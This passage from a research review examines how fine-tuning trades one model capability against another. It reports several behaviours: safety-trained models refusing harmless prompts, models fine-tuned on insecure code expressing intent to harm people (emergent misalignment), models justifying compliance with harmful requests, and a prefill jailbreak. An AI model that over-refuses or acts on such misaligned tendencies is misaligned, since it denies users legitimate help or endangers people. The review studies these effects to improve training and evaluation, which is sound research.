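Xie and colleagues repeated the training with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model. With the restated DirectRefusal data, safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning was 59.2%, slightly above the baseline. With the original data, safety didn't improve at all, so that run isn't a fair comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't fully settle the previous section's question of whether the loss was necessary, but it shows that the model could score high on both axes.

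The QLoRA model may still have lost something that these averages don't measure. After full training on the original datasets, s1.1-7B refused about half of the harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones with DirectRefusal or STAR-1, and 19% with R1-ACT. Before training, it refused none. Part of the safety gain therefore came from a lower threshold for refusing, and showing that QLoRA avoided any loss would require testing its model on these prompts too.

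### Why a model's own answers may do less damage

Restating the data brings it closer to what the model would have written. Reinforcement learning usually gets closer still, because the model trains on answers it has just produced. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use B would push B towards 100%. If the model sampled its own answers and learned only from the correct ones, it could end with A at 75% and B at 25%. Both models would always be right, but the second would keep the original 3:1 ratio of A to B.

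The KL divergence measures the difference. For a new distribution p and an original distribution q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

summed over the possible answers. It is ln 10, or about 2.3, for the model that always answers B, and ln 2.5, or about 0.9, for the model that learned from its own correct answers. No distribution that is always correct has a smaller divergence than this, because the divergence is at least −ln of the original probability of being correct, here 0.4.

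Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give an explanation of this kind for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task, in language and robotics models, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. They argue that, among the many ways to solve the new task, reinforcement learning favours those with a small KL divergence from the original model, whereas the solution supervised fine-tuning reaches depends on its demonstrations and can be far from the original model. A later section discusses whether this distance can predict forgetting in advance.

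The explanation doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe in general. If the reward favours a harmful answer, the closest policy with a high reward is still harmful. A small divergence on the new task's prompts also doesn't guarantee small changes on other prompts.

### The side effects of different alignment methods

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using a reward learned from people's preferences. The models trained with reinforcement learning generalised better to unfamiliar instructions but gave less varied answers.

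Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this to more methods and axes. They started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. They trained copies of it on preferences about both instructions and safety, using DPO, ORPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) or KTO (which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad). A much larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the scores on out-of-distribution prompts. The first four columns are percentages, and diversity is an index from 0 to 1.

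| Model | Safety | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 9.9 | 0.536 |
| DPO | 91.7 | 66.2 | 25.6 | 63.2 | 0.522 |
| PPO | 86.2 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 0.536 |
| KTO | 80.3 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 0.500 |
| ORPO | 71.2 | 62.1 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 0.559 |

Proactivity here means explaining risks or offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. DPO gained 31.5 points in safety and lost 23.1 in conciseness. PPO gained 26 points in safety and also became more concise, so a large safety gain didn't require longer answers. But PPO's factuality fell by 1.6 points, and its refusals of harmless instructions rose from 1.4% to 5.2%.

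Janiak and colleagues only partly reproduced the loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues found. One of their three diversity measures compares the meanings of 16 answers to the same prompt. On this measure, answers after PPO training were more varied than the starting model's on two of the four datasets and less varied on the other two, while answers after KTO training were less varied on all four. Janiak and colleagues nevertheless describe every method except ORPO as reducing diversity.

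The starting model had received no safety data, so comparing it with the trained copies shows the combined effect of the method and the safety data. Comparisons among the four methods are better controlled, but their learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten. Tuning each method further might change the ranking.

### Warmth and factual reliability

The target axis can also be a style. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the result, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. To score warmth, they used another language model to estimate whether a text was more likely to come from a friend or a stranger. All five models became warmer, but the normalised score has no natural unit for comparing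 this gain with a loss.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested reliability with questions that had verifiable answers. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that controlled for model and task. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, much larger than this average for ordinary questions.

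The difference in error rate between the warm models and the originals depended on how the user asked. In a separate analysis, it was 6.8 points for unmodified questions and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, such as a wrong answer to the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. A test that uses only unmodified questions would underestimate the loss of accuracy for users who express sadness or a false belief.

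As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, depending on the condition, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout. This rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have caused the damage. Warm answers were also shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after controlling for length. Telling two of the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

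General ability and safety seemed mostly unaffected. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The most common tests for side effects would therefore have missed most of the loss.

### When the safety score is wrong

Evaluators can mistake a change in the form of a model's answers for a change in its safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset. They tested each fine-tuned model on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the training data. Llama Guard classified each response as harmful or not, and a second judge assessed whether the model had complied.

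One of the datasets was ARC, a set of school science questions whose answers are single letters. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 78.2% to 86.9% on ARC, while its harmful responses apparently rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 91.0% and apparent harmfulness from 6.8% to 35.8%. These figures make the generalisation collapse look more severe than it was, because after learning to answer with a letter, the models tended to do the same when asked for something dangerous, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless responses as unsafe. The letters were harmless, but the models had lost some ability to answer open questions, which is a real failure.

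Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of test can reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B gave harmful responses at a rate well below the baseline on SORRY-Bench but above it on another collection of harmful requests. The choice of judge matters too. As Llama-1B was trained on general instructions, it gave fewer harmful responses according to Llama Guard but complied with more requests according to the other judge. Both results may be correct, since a model can respond to a dangerous request without refusing or giving dangerous help.

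Among the earlier results, these problems cast the most doubt on the differences between objectives in *Objective Matters*, because those differences amount to a few points on one benchmark with one classifier, and training on GSM8K could have changed how the models wrote their answers. A coherence check and a second judge would strengthen the evidence.

Xie and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard and also checked results by hand. Mistaking nonsense for harm would make their trained models look less safe, so it can't explain the large safety gains. The choice of test is a bigger concern. Models trained on R1-ACT averaged 98.4% safety on three benchmarks, but a different judge found 40% of responses harmful on a fourth. The reasoning losses don't depend on a safety judge.

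Janiak and colleagues had 1,920 answers assessed by people, who agreed with the automatic judge on safety in 98.4% of cases. The models trained with DPO and PPO were also much safer than the starting model on both out-of-distribution safety datasets, though which of the two was safer depended on the dataset. The main result of Ibrahim and colleagues is less vulnerable to scoring errors, because their questions had known answers and they checked the automatic scores against human ones. Their finding that refusals didn't change comes from a single benchmark, so it might not hold on another.

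### Can a few aligned examples prevent the loss?

A common precaution is to mix some examples of good behaviour into the training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this and several other methods in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which normally also causes emergent misalignment, and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. This was a controlled stand-in for any behaviour that a developer wants in one setting only. To protect the model's behaviour elsewhere, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

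The experimenters present the results as Pareto plots, in which each point is a trained model. The vertical axis shows how often the model gives the intended bad advice on medical questions, and the horizontal axis shows how often it gives aligned answers to broad questions, so the ideal model would be in the top right corner. The experimenters get a series of points for each method by changing a setting, such as how much weight the aligned examples have. If one method's points lie above and to the right of another's, that method is better on both axes.

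Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing in the 300 examples slightly reduced general alignment in this setting. Giving the examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The examples were more useful in a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from its original output probabilities on them. This method and DPO gave the best combinations of alignment and medical task learning, though a trade-off remained.

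Mixing and the KL penalty may have different effects because mixing uses ordinary training, which pushes the model towards the exact text of each aligned example from the first step, even if the original model would have given a different and equally good answer. The KL penalty has no effect at first, because the model still matches the original, and it grows only as the model drifts. It also uses the original model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, instead of just the one in the example. This explanation is consistent with the benefit Xie and colleagues found from restating data in the model's own words, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

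Mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better, so the failure of these 300 examples doesn't show that mixing always fails. Azarbal and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the data proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. Removing the part of each update that conflicted with the aligned examples gave the best combination of scores in this experiment, but results varied widely across six runs.

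The curves in such plots show the best models the experimenters found, which may fall short of the true Pareto frontier. For example, SafeLoRA, which adjusts a model's finished LoRA update to fit directions associated with its original alignment training, did worse than other methods in the medical experiment. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to Llama-8B after training on GSM8K, accuracy was 67.8% and harmfulness 3.2%, compared with 68.5% and 6.9% for ordinary LoRA and 45.9% and 5.1% for the baseline. The adjusted model was more accurate and less harmful than the baseline, and its accuracy was only 0.7 points lower than with ordinary LoRA.

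### From one recipe to many

A controlled comparison can show that a particular combination of model, data, objective and settings caused a loss. The evidence is stronger when experimenters repeat the training with different random seeds, since one run may be unusual. The two experiments on the quantity and restating of DirectRefusal data illustrate this risk. The first included a run with 600 original examples, and the second reports 29.0% accuracy for what appears to be the same condition. If the first experiment's lowest accuracy, 16.4%, came from that run, the two results differ by almost 13 points.

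It is hard to say how common this pattern is, as the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues show. They report the most accurate ordinary LoRA model for each of 16 combinations of model and verifiable task. Accuracy rose in all 16, while measured harmfulness rose in 11 and fell in 5. Of the 11 increases, 8 were smaller than 3 points, and the two largest were in the Qwen models that had learned to answer with letters. The number of collapses could be anywhere from 0 to 11, depending on the threshold for failure and how those two models are treated.

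Even an agreed count wouldn't give a rate for AI models in general. The researchers chose small open models and convenient datasets, and other experimenters choose data because they expect it to cause harm. Developers of large commercial models train their models in many stages, often test for side effects as they go, and can discard versions that fail. Estimating how often models gain on one axis and fail on another requires evidence from a wider range of models, including those that people use.

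## When the loss appears during training

Testing a model only before and after fine-tuning can show a gain on one axis and a loss on another, but not which came first. Developers need to know the order because it determines whether stopping earlier would help. If the loss comes after most of the gain, stopping earlier avoids the loss and keeps most of the gain. If the two happen together, stopping earlier gives up the gain as well. If the loss comes first and later goes away, stopping early leaves the model at its worst. In the one-parameter example, the off-target axis improved before it got worse, which only a test in the middle of training could have shown. Several research groups have therefore tested many checkpoints from the same run.

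### A loss that follows the gain

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then sometimes expressed willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated things. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, and saved checkpoints of the open models during fine-tuning.

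One copy of each model was trained on insecure code and another on secure code, as a control for the effects of fine-tuning on code in general. Training took about 40 steps, one pass through 5,400 examples. To test alignment, each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. For an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun.

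The alignment gap is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if this gap was statistically significant (p < 0.05). GPT-4o was misaligned. Of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both random seeds. Three others were misaligned with one seed, and six with neither. Llama-3.1-8B has an alignment result for only one seed, which showed almost no gap.

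That makes seven misaligned runs out of 23. For each of the seven, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the gap was not yet significant, which they call safe. They then calculated how much of the task the model had learned by that point,

task learned = (S₀ − S_t) / (S₀ − S_end),

where S is the security of the model's code on held-out problems at the start, at step t and at the end. S falls as the model learns to write insecure code. The last column of the table gives the last safe step on a different test, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

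| Run | Final alignment gap | Last safe step | Task learned by then | Last safe step for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% | no loss |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% | no loss |
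| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run with seed 100, for example, the gap stayed near zero up to step 8, a fifth of the way through training. By then the model had trained on about 1,000 examples, and the insecurity of its code had reached 93.3% of its peak. The gap then grew quickly to 3.06 points by the end of training, so almost all of the misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the task.

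In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. In the other two, stopping at that checkpoint would have meant giving up some of the task, 13% in one and 25% in the other. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that developers can usually prevent it by stopping early.

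### How safe the safe checkpoints are

A checkpoint that counts as safe may still have a real gap that isn't statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the final gap of 2.29 points has a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the earlier checkpoints were equally noisy, one with a gap of 1.7 points would have counted as safe. Qwen3-235B counts as misaligned with a gap of only 1.02 points because its scores are less noisy, so the same gap can count as safe in one model and misaligned in another.

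Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the safe checkpoints after scoring all of them, working backwards from the end of the run until one passed. This makes a pass by chance more likely. If four successive checkpoints have the same real gap and the test detects it 80% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The problem is most serious for the three runs whose last safe step was 28 or later, since those models were misaligned with only one of their two seeds, and least serious for DeepSeek-V3.1, where every checkpoint after step 8 failed. A developer could get a fairer estimate by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and testing it with another.

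A model may also become misaligned before this shows in ordinary use. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) designed to bring out bad behaviour. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained insecure one, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage. With three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained copy's 52% to 53% than to the secure copy's 21% to 27%. In that model, most of the tendency had formed by the "safe" checkpoint, and stopping early only kept it from showing by default.

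OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. Instead they trained it at 3% of the default learning rate, the only reduced rate they tried. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

### Losses that arrive with the gain

In a single run, a model can get worse on one axis before it has learned most of the task, and on another only afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed safe on the alignment test until step 36, when it had learned 98.5% of the task. But it was already significantly less truthful after step 3, when it had learned only 5.9%. Its truthfulness and the security of its code fell together, with a correlation of 0.89 across checkpoints. No stopping point would have kept both the new skill and the original truthfulness.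 In the Llama-3.1-70B run with seed 100, truthfulness fell before the model had learned any of the task.

In the other 11 of the 13 runs that lost truthfulness, stopping early would have avoided the loss and kept 99% of task performance on average. But only 5 of the 15 runs that lost truthfulness or general alignment lost both, so a developer who monitored only one would often have missed a loss in the other. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that truthfulness fails earlier than general alignment because it is closer to the trained behaviour, which is writing insecure code without telling the user. Their figures give this little support. In the five runs with both losses, the loss of truthfulness became significant after the loss of general alignment in three, at the same step in one, and earlier only in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base.

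Stopping early also failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint at 90% or more of training progress. On average, the last safe checkpoint came at 38.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 93% average for code, because progress here is measured by the fall in training loss and not by performance on the task. It's also debatable whether the misalignment is a side effect. The alignment test includes questions about human safety, so a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice may do badly on it simply by doing what it learned. Truthfulness is a better measure of side effects here. It fell in seven of the 12 models, and in four of those seven, stopping early at 90% or more of training progress would have avoided the fall.

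In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They tested the model every 25 steps with eight harmless questions. Misaligned answers became much more common as soon as the risky training began. About 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of them, and the model then stayed aligned even during the second round of risky training.

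But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the safe data to match the length of the risky data, returning to the risky data misaligned the model again, which means the apparent immunity had come from the difference in length. They also report in their abstract that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but in one caption they describe the model realigning soon after the change, so this part of the result is less clear.

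Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but conclude that the evidence for it is less robust than earlier work claimed. They studied only one model and tested neither insecure code nor early stopping, so their results don't contradict those of Schreiber and Goldstein. They do raise a doubt about comparisons between insecure and secure code, which isolate the effect of insecurity only if the two datasets are otherwise alike. If one dataset had longer answers, for example, this could change the size of the gap or the step at which it appears.

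Scoring could also make a gradual loss look sudden. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned when a judge scores it below 30 out of 100, so the misalignment rate can jump when many answers slip from just above this threshold to just below it. Schreiber and Goldstein checked for a related problem by comparing average scores with the share of low-scoring answers. Both measures identified the same seven final models.

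Both groups also used StrongREJECT, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and it detected very little. GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code, although its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 19.5 points lower with the insecure code. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on StrongREJECT either. A developer who tested every checkpoint only for refusals could have missed the loss throughout training.

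### Losses that go away

A loss can also come before most of the gain. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning written by a larger model. They trained it for 640 steps, which made eight passes through the data. The table shows average scores over three runs, in per cent, and the average length of the answers to coding problems, in tokens.

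| Step | Competition mathematics | Coding | Following instructions | Length of coding answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

At step 20, the model had gained almost 10 points in competition mathematics but lost 22 in coding and almost 29 in following instructions, which looks like a severe generalisation collapse. At step 80, after one pass through the data, instruction following was still 6 points below the baseline. By the end of training, it had fully recovered, and coding was 17 points above the baseline. Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery". They argue that some earlier reports that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning doesn't generalise resulted from stopping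 training too early.

Longer answers may explain part of the dip. At step 20, answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, averaged 27,300 tokens, up from 900, and the evaluation allowed at most 32,768. Many answers probably reached the limit before the model got to a conclusion. The model seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned to reason usefully. The limit can't fully explain the dip in coding, though, because the answers were even longer at step 40, when accuracy had already recovered.

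The same training on code produced a similar dip and recovery, as did training on reasoning written by a different model. But recovery isn't guaranteed. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved greatly in mathematics and coding, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end. When trained on short solutions of mixed quality instead of the long reasoning, Qwen3-14B-Base fell to 6.5% in coding at step 40, recovered only to 20.4%, and didn't improve in competition mathematics. The smallest of the four Qwen3 models that Ren and colleagues trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. An evaluator who sees a dip at step 20 can't tell from that score alone whether it will last.

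Further training can also bring the loss back. In one run, Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, held it constant and trained for 1,280 steps. The coding score fell to 16.7% at step 20, rose to 51.3% at step 320 and then fell to 30.9% by the end. From step 320 to the end, the score on competition mathematics, the target, also fell, from 56.7% to 37.0%. The best checkpoints were in the middle of the run, and comparing only the first and last would have suggested that learning mathematics had made the model worse at coding throughout.

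Cautious training is therefore not always safer. Schreiber and Goldstein removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment by using a much lower learning rate. But when Ren and colleagues cut their learning rate to a fifth and trained for one pass, instruction following fell from 64.2% to 40.5%, compared with a fall to 54.3% at the usual rate. The model also learned less mathematics, and training ended while it was still in the dip. The results may differ because some tasks are harder to learn than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned nearly all of the insecure coding task in 8 steps, whereas long reasoning took hundreds.

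Safety declined even though coding recovered. Ren and colleagues gave three models 300 harmful instructions at several checkpoints and found that training on long reasoning made all three substantially more likely to comply. An early test of coding alone would have suggested a loss that later went away, and would have missed the more important loss of safety. A test of only reasoning and coding at the end of training would also have missed the loss of safety.

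To find the cause, Ren and colleagues trained copies on the same mathematics problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, and the safety of these copies declined much less. After training with the reasoning, Qwen3-14B-Base often generated justifications for complying, for example that a harmful request was for educational purposes. A rule-based detector found such passages in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% for the copy trained without the reasoning and 6.3% for the original model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and came to treat its own tendency to refuse as an obstacle.

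The comparison is good evidence that the mathematics didn't cause the loss of generalisation. It is weaker evidence that persistence played a role, because removing the reasoning also made the training answers far shorter. Length could explain part of the difference, as it could with the financial advice. Training on equally long answers without backtracking or searching would help separate the effects of length and persistence.

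### Sudden swings during pre-training

Abilities can also come and go during pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. One test gives the model a list of solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the sequence. If 68 − 62 comes after 32 solved problems, a model that does the arithmetic answers 6, and one that continues the pattern answers 33.

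OLMo3-32B answered 81% of these problems correctly after training on 2.17 trillion tokens. Its accuracy fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion and returned to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found similar swings, which they call "mode-hopping", in several other tests where a tempting shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In one, the model read about 90 biographical facts and had to work out who they described. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it named the person correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

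Sampling noise can't explain a swing of this size. The arithmetic test has 494 problems, so the standard error at 81% accuracy is less than 2 points, and Wen and colleagues averaged over four random choices of examples. They also tested the same checkpoints on ten common datasets, including mathematics word problems and general knowledge, and those scores stayed stable. Badly formatted answers can't explain the swing either, because in most of the tests they directly compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

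Accuracy can still exaggerate a change. If the correct answer is slightly more probable than the incorrect one on every problem, accuracy is 100%, and a small shift in those probabilities can bring it down to 0%. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. This difference would change only a little in such a case, but they still found the swings.

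They also tested whether the model's answers were fluctuating from one training step to the next. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they trained for one more step, varying the amount of data and the learning rate, and the answers barely changed. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them. The model's behaviour is therefore stable over one step but can reverse over the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints.

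OLMo3-32B probably still knew how to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens but followed the pattern instead, since its scores on ordinary mathematics problems remained stable. Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. To test the role of data, they continued training one checkpoint on text from parts of the original run that had favoured one behaviour or the other. With each selection, the model settled into the expected behaviour, while with randomly chosen text it kept fluctuating. These results support the claim about data, at least for the arithmetic test, but they don't show that limited capacity is the cause.

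Mode-hopping resembles generalisation collapse, but it doesn't require a target axis to improve while the other one fails. It makes collapse harder to measure. An evaluator who used the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens as the baseline and tested again at 2.19 trillion would report a very large loss, while one who started at 2.19 trillion would report a very large gain. Scores on similar tests don't necessarily rise and fall together. When Wen and colleagues reversed the labels in two sets of film reviews, so that the model had to call positive reviews negative, the correlation between its scores on the two sets across checkpoints was only 0.43.

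### How the starting checkpoint affects later losses

These swings also affect fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of pre-training checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly over pre-training. Schreiber and Goldstein tested each open model from a single released starting point, so their count of 2 in 12 might have been different if the developers had released slightly earlier or later versions.

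In another experiment, Wen and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety data, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on resistance to an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pre-trained model, which developers would normally use. The evidence is limited to one model and a few checkpoints, but the two checkpoints differed much more in robustness than one would expect from their ordinary benchmark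 scores.

Longer pre-training can also make later fine-tuning less successful, though this loss is more gradual. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the curvature argument, gave the same instruction training to two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small model. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens ended up more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They argue that a model's abilities become more sensitive to any change in its weights as pre-training goes on, so the same fine-tuning does more damage. "Overtrained" here refers to pre-training, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein use it for fine-tuning that continues after the model has learned the task. A developer who stops fine-tuning at the right step could still lose more of the model's abilities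 than necessary by starting from a checkpoint that was pre-trained for too long.

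## Comparisons across models and tests, and which axes to report

Evaluators can't test everything that users might ask of a model, so they must choose which axes to measure. An axis adds little if another score already predicts it. Researchers have looked for predictable scores mainly by comparing many models. These comparisons help evaluators choose axes, but a pattern across models may not hold when a single model is changed.

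### When one score predicts another

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on familiar (in-distribution) data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later set of photographs in the same ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. Training for longer, using more data or changing the model's size moved a model along the line but not away from it.

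Even when models fall on such a line, their out-of-distribution accuracy can be much lower than their in-distribution accuracy. An evaluator therefore needs the out-of-distribution test to find out how often a model will be wrong on the new data, although that test hardly changes the ranking of the models.

The relationship failed on Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on another image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A line fitted to models trained one way can therefore give wrong predictions for models trained another way, and a developer using a new fine-tuning method doesn't know in advance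 which line applies.

### When the relationship reverses

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This can happen when a feature helps in the training data but misleads elsewhere, such as a background that appears with one class in training and another in the test. Relying more on that background raises a classifier's in-distribution accuracy and lowers its out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can also make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

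Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher in-distribution accuracy can go with lower out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly all of the ten networks, the two accuracies tended to move in opposite directions. The differences were small, so they trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and clearly showed the inverse pattern, as well as a region where both accuracies rose together.

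When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The pattern therefore depended on which models they compared. Comparisons of released models may have the same weakness, since developers tend to release versions that did well on the tests they care about.

Most of these classifiers came from a method that developers don't normally use, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations of varying strength with standard training methods, in four of five other datasets. In two of these, choosing the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy meant giving up out-of-distribution accuracy.

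### Do out-of-distribution tests agree with one another?

Boglioni and colleagues examined whether one out-of-distribution test can stand in for the rest in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset, then tested them on that dataset and seven others. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

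| Model | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | RTE | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2-32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 70.9 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

OPT-30B and OLMo2-32B look about equally good on SNLI, MNLI and RTE. But OPT-30B is 16 points better on SciTail, and OLMo2-32B is 20 points better on PAWS, where OPT-30B does no better than chance. Testing only on the first three datasets would miss both differences.

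Boglioni and colleagues also wanted to know whether the tests rise and fall together during training. An ordinary correlation would be misleading, because a model that gets better at the task tends to improve on every test. For each test d they therefore fitted a curve f_d that predicts the score from in-distribution performance, and calculated the residual at each checkpoint t,

e_t(d) = s_t(d) − f_d(s_t(in-distribution)),

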